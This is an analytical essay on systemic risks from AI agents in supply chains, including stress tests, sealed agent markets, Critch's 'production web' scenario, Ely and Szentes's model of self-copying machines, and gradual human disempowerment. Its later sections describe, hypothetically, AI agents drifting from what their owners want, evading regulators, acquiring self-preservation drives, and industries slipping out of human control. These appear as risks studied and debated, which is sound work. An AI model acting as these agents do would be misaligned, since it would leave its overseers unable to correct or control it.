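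Shared faults could make the insurance market fragile. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 packers, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss each year. On average it pays £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will seldom pay more than £20 million. If all the packers use the same model and always fail together, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion about once a century. Few insurers could survive that, so they would need to limit how many customers rely on one model. These limits would also give firms a financial reason to choose a less popular model.

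### Stress tests by supervisors

Financial supervisors have thought most about failures that involve many firms. Reed and colleagues report that the British House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. They also expected Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by then, which would place governance duties on non-bank companies that supply banks. The EU already has rules for firms that provide important computing services to its financial sector.

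Supervisors are less sure who should answer for an agent's decisions. Named senior managers at British financial firms are personally responsible for meeting the standards of the Financial Conduct Authority, which had suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. But the regulator's Mills Review of 2026 left the question to future reform of liability law, and warned that AI systems might make decisions for which the regulator could not identify anyone as responsible.

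A stress test for food would put copies of many firms' agents into one simulated supply chain and add a heatwave, a false report of crop disease and a cloud outage. This would come closer to testing the network than any certificate for a single agent. Supervisors would have to repeat the test often as firms updated their agents, and it would cover only the shocks the supervisors thought to include. They would also need the power to make firms hand over their agents, with their real instructions and tools. Financial regulators have much of that power, but the salad trade has no supervisor whose job is to keep the whole supply chain stable.

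### Partly sealed markets

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest containing failures by separating agents' markets from the rest of the economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade, and call it permeable if events inside and outside it can affect each other. Sealing these markets completely would make them useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. But the researchers expect a large and very permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design a different one.

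People could partly seal off an agent market by giving the agents their own currency and overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose hauliers' agents trade lorry space in credits, and no haulier can buy more than £1,000 of credits a day. If faulty agents bid a space up to a hundred times its usual price, each haulier can lose at most the credits it already holds plus £1,000 for each day the fault continues. Anthropic's office market had a similar limit, since each agent had only $100 to spend.

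A limit on money would not protect the goods, because if the faulty agents won all the lorry space, other firms' lettuce would still sit on the dock. A seal therefore seems better suited to trade in things like computing time than to trade in food. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents in riskier sectors might first have to prove themselves in a fully sealed test market. This is easier to arrange and would at least keep early mistakes from affecting real goods.

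The case for partial seals rests mostly on analogy with high-speed share trading, and small trials like Anthropic's can't show whether a boundary would hold in a large market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that how permeable the boundary is depends on everyone's choices, so no firm can control it alone. A haulier that accepted ordinary money from any agent, at any hour and without limit, would probably win business from hauliers that accepted only the credits.

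## Whether people could lose control of an automated industry

Guardrails, records and stress tests help only while people can act on what they learn. If people lost control of an industry, its firms would keep trading, but owners, customers and governments could no longer change what it produced or for whom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. No industry has escaped human control in this way, so the arguments about whether one could rest on stories, a mathematical model and comparisons with history.

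### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells the best-known story. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with each other. Eventually robotic factories and firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Critch calls this network a production web. Most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

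Each firm aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but its exact goal is encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret. At first people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Competition cases fail because it is hard to show that consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

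Critch varies the details to show that they hardly matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but firms move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, so stricter ones relax their rules. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Whoever is leading, if one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up. Similarly, if one salad packer went back to human buyers and became slower, supermarkets could move their orders to faster packers, and the supply chain would stay as automated as before.

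But replacing all the agents might stop a process that would survive the replacement of any one of them. If every packer's agent refused to drain a shared aquifer, no rival could win orders by draining it. Critch accepts this. He thinks it is arguably necessary both to give all the agents strong preferences against harming people and to reduce the competitive pressure.

### Would the agents have to be misaligned?

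Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that competition explains why the firms in the story produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never benefit. A firm whose agents served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as it could. But it would hand over the proceeds when shareholders asked, and it would not destroy the water they drink. Christiano concluded that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the agents fail to do what the people they act for want.

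He also argued that looking after people costs too little for ruthless firms to win by neglecting it. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it will have changed by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

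The group would lose about a third of its share (Christiano's own rough figure was half) while becoming nearly 7,000 times richer.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and can decline. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board often to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer, even after the executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law makes such agreements harder. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

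They disagree partly about what to call this drift, but whether it would be dangerous is a question of fact. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so agents that are very nearly aligned may still fail. An agent that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions. Those mistakes are tolerable if someone corrects each one, but not if each one makes the next more likely.

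Critch has not shown that firms gain a lot by consulting their owners less, or that the resulting drift builds up before owners notice, and his argument needs both. The gain is probably small in salad production, where an hour's delay rarely matters as long as the lorry still leaves on time, but it could be large in finance or chip design. Christiano's argument needs agents to stay faithful when nobody checks them for long periods, including when they choose or train their successors, and he has not shown that they do.

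Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a handful of governments control a large share of the world economy and could force a slowdown. He said their AI advisers, if honest, would warn leaders of the danger. Critch was less confident that governments would cooperate. He put the chance that competing societies gradually give up control until humanity dies out this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system. Both figures were his personal estimates from 2021.

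### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a mechanism for drift. In the model, machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. A machine's software determines how it divides its output between the two, and the machine copies that software into every machine it builds. Firms decide only how much electricity each machine gets.

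Suppose each machine makes three units of output. A sound machine builds one replacement and makes two units of goods. A copying error then creates a faulty type that builds 1.1 machines and makes 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two types apart, both get the same electricity, and after 50 generations there are 117 times as many faulty machines as at the start, while the number of sound machines is unchanged.

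If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the faulty machines. Firms would then give those machines less electricity, and the machines would die out. But Ely and Szentes prove that even slight uncertainty can make this protection fail. In their main case, buyers see a noisy measurement of how many machines each machine has built.

Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer. A sound machine's measurement can then never exceed 1.1, so suppose buyers scrap everything built by a machine whose measurement does. Each generation, the number of faulty machines is multiplied by the number of copies each one makes times its chance of escaping detection, so the faulty type spreads if that product is above 1.

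| Copies the faulty machine makes | Growth with errors up to 0.1 | Growth with errors up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.919 | 0.525 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.990 |
| 1.002 | 1.0018 | 1.0012 |

Better measurement stops a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself but not one that makes 1.002. As the fault gets smaller, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage from extra copying, so a small enough fault can always spread. In the only stable outcome, so many machines share the electricity that each can barely replace itself, and people get no goods. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets do not waste resources.

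The proof depends on several assumptions, some of which are easy to violate. It assumes that machines copy their own software, but a developer today can install every agent from one master file and check that the copies are identical. Ely and Szentes suggest that AI systems that help train other AI systems fit this assumption more closely. The proof also assumes that firms cannot tell a machine to make more goods.

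The outcome also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and it would die out under the same scrapping rule, as would every other faulty type. If records showed which machine built which, an inspector could average thousands of measurements from one family of machines and find even a very small fault.

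The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the faulty machines would multiply. At a growth rate of 1.0012, they would take nearly 580 generations to double, which leaves plenty of time to improve the inspections unless generations are very short. The model has no inspectors or regulators, so it shows that prices alone may not keep machines working for people, but it doesn't rule out that something else could.

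Arguments from natural selection also depend on how closely AI development resembles evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. If a packer chooses its next ordering agent by testing, the process is more like breeding than competition in the wild, though careless breeding can still produce a bad agent.

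### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even without faulty copies or runaway companies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. A supermarket needs staff who are willing to work and shoppers who can pay. If agents did the work and most of the buying, the supermarket would have less reason to treat human staff or shoppers well, even if every agent followed its instructions.

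Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may become richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose households spend 70 units and the rest of the economy spends 30. If household spending doubles and other spending grows 20-fold, households can buy twice as much but account for only 19% of spending. In the absolute kind, automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

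Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxed automated firms and paid everyone an income, people would depend more on the government, which would depend less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison and argues for passing the tax before governments lose their reason to do so. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports acting early but also suggests that governments with such revenue need not start ignoring their citizens.

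Critics question whether gradual disempowerment is likely and whether it would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose influence. For example, mass unemployment might cause enough unrest to stop investment in AI long before people became powerless.

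*Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers an earlier stage of automation, arguing that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects people's values less well, an industry could drift away from those values while every buyer still had a job. A supermarket buyer who accepts nearly all of an agent's suggestions might, without noticing, choose quite different growers from a buyer who works alone.

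Current safety tests would probably miss a loss of control over a whole industry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that xAI, an AI company, treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk and measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy in its models. A model could do well on both measures and still be part of an industry that no longer responds to people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the industry itself, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money AI spends without supervision.

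### Going back to manual work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether society could deal with such problems as they emerge. In an automated industry, that depends on whether people could take the work back from the agents.

Skills may disappear before agents are ready to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary. A haulier that has 20 planners, loses 10% of them each year and hires no replacements will have seven left after ten years.

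People who stay in the job may also get worse at it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the change and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain some of the drop. These doctors were still examining patients regularly, so planners who had stopped planning altogether might lose more skill.

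A company can return to manual work while it still has the staff to do it, as the shipping company Maersk did when malware disabled its computers in June 2017. According to its chairman at the time, staff kept about 80% of the usual volume moving by hand while engineers spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. But its staff had been using those computers until the day of the attack, so they already knew the ports and the customers. After ten years of full automation, a company might have few people who know either.

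Keeping a few people for difficult cases preserves skill but not much capacity. Suppose a supermarket's agents place 2,000 orders a day and two human buyers handle the 20 unusual ones. If a buyer can place 100 orders a day by hand, the two could manage 200, or 10% of the total. They would also need suppliers who still took orders by telephone. They couldn't order from a supplier whose system accepted only digitally signed orders from other agents, so one firm can't restore manual trade by itself.

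Dependence also makes an automated industry harder to shut down. In one of Critch's versions, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who need them. That version assumes that governments would shut everything down at once. A government could instead return one region or one product at a time to human control, if it had enough trained people. This would be easiest early on, when people still know how to do the work, but that is also when the evidence of harm is weakest.

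Regular practice would keep people able to run an industry by hand. A food distributor could run one depot by hand for a day each month to find out which passwords, phone numbers and skills were missing. Practice costs money, so a distributor that skipped it could undercut the others unless a rule required it of all of them. PJM's tariff already contains a related rule for electricity, which provides for staff to dispatch power plants by hand if the software fails.

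### What leverage people would keep

Automated firms would still have owners with a financial reason to supervise them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners. It answers the worry that this would speed up human disempowerment partly by noting that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway. It also notes that owners would not naturally let an agent spend company assets on its own whims. This protection fails if owners can't tell what the agent is spending money on, or can no longer control it through their votes.

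Owners' control also doesn't protect everyone else. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked when these effects would amount to human disempowerment rather than a concentration of power. If a thousand shareholders fully controlled the food industry, it would still be under human control, but most people would have no control over it. Even the shareholders can end up worse off when the share price rises, if the company raised it by polluting their river.

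Customers have the most leverage where people are the final buyers. A boycott by half of households would cut an industry's sales by 35% if households bought 70% of its output, but by only 2.5% if they bought 5%. Food is eaten only by people and their animals, so a food industry that stopped serving them would have no buyers. Food alone is therefore unlikely to form a production web. Steel, electricity and construction are more likely to, because automated firms can sell these to each other. Food production could still suffer, because those industries might outbid farms for land, water and power.

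Courts can make firms pay for harm and order them to stop if someone can prove the harm and identify a company with assets to seize. In Critch's story, this protection fails because goods become so cheap that customers seem to have lost nothing. Laws on water or land use would not have that weakness, because a regulator can measure a falling water table even if lettuce gets cheaper.

Regulators also have physical leverage, because farms, depots and power stations need land, licences and grid connections, and can't move abroad as easily as software. But inspectors must be able to see what is happening without relying on the agents they inspect. Their government must also be willing to lose the firms' taxes, and to find another way of feeding people while the depots are closed.
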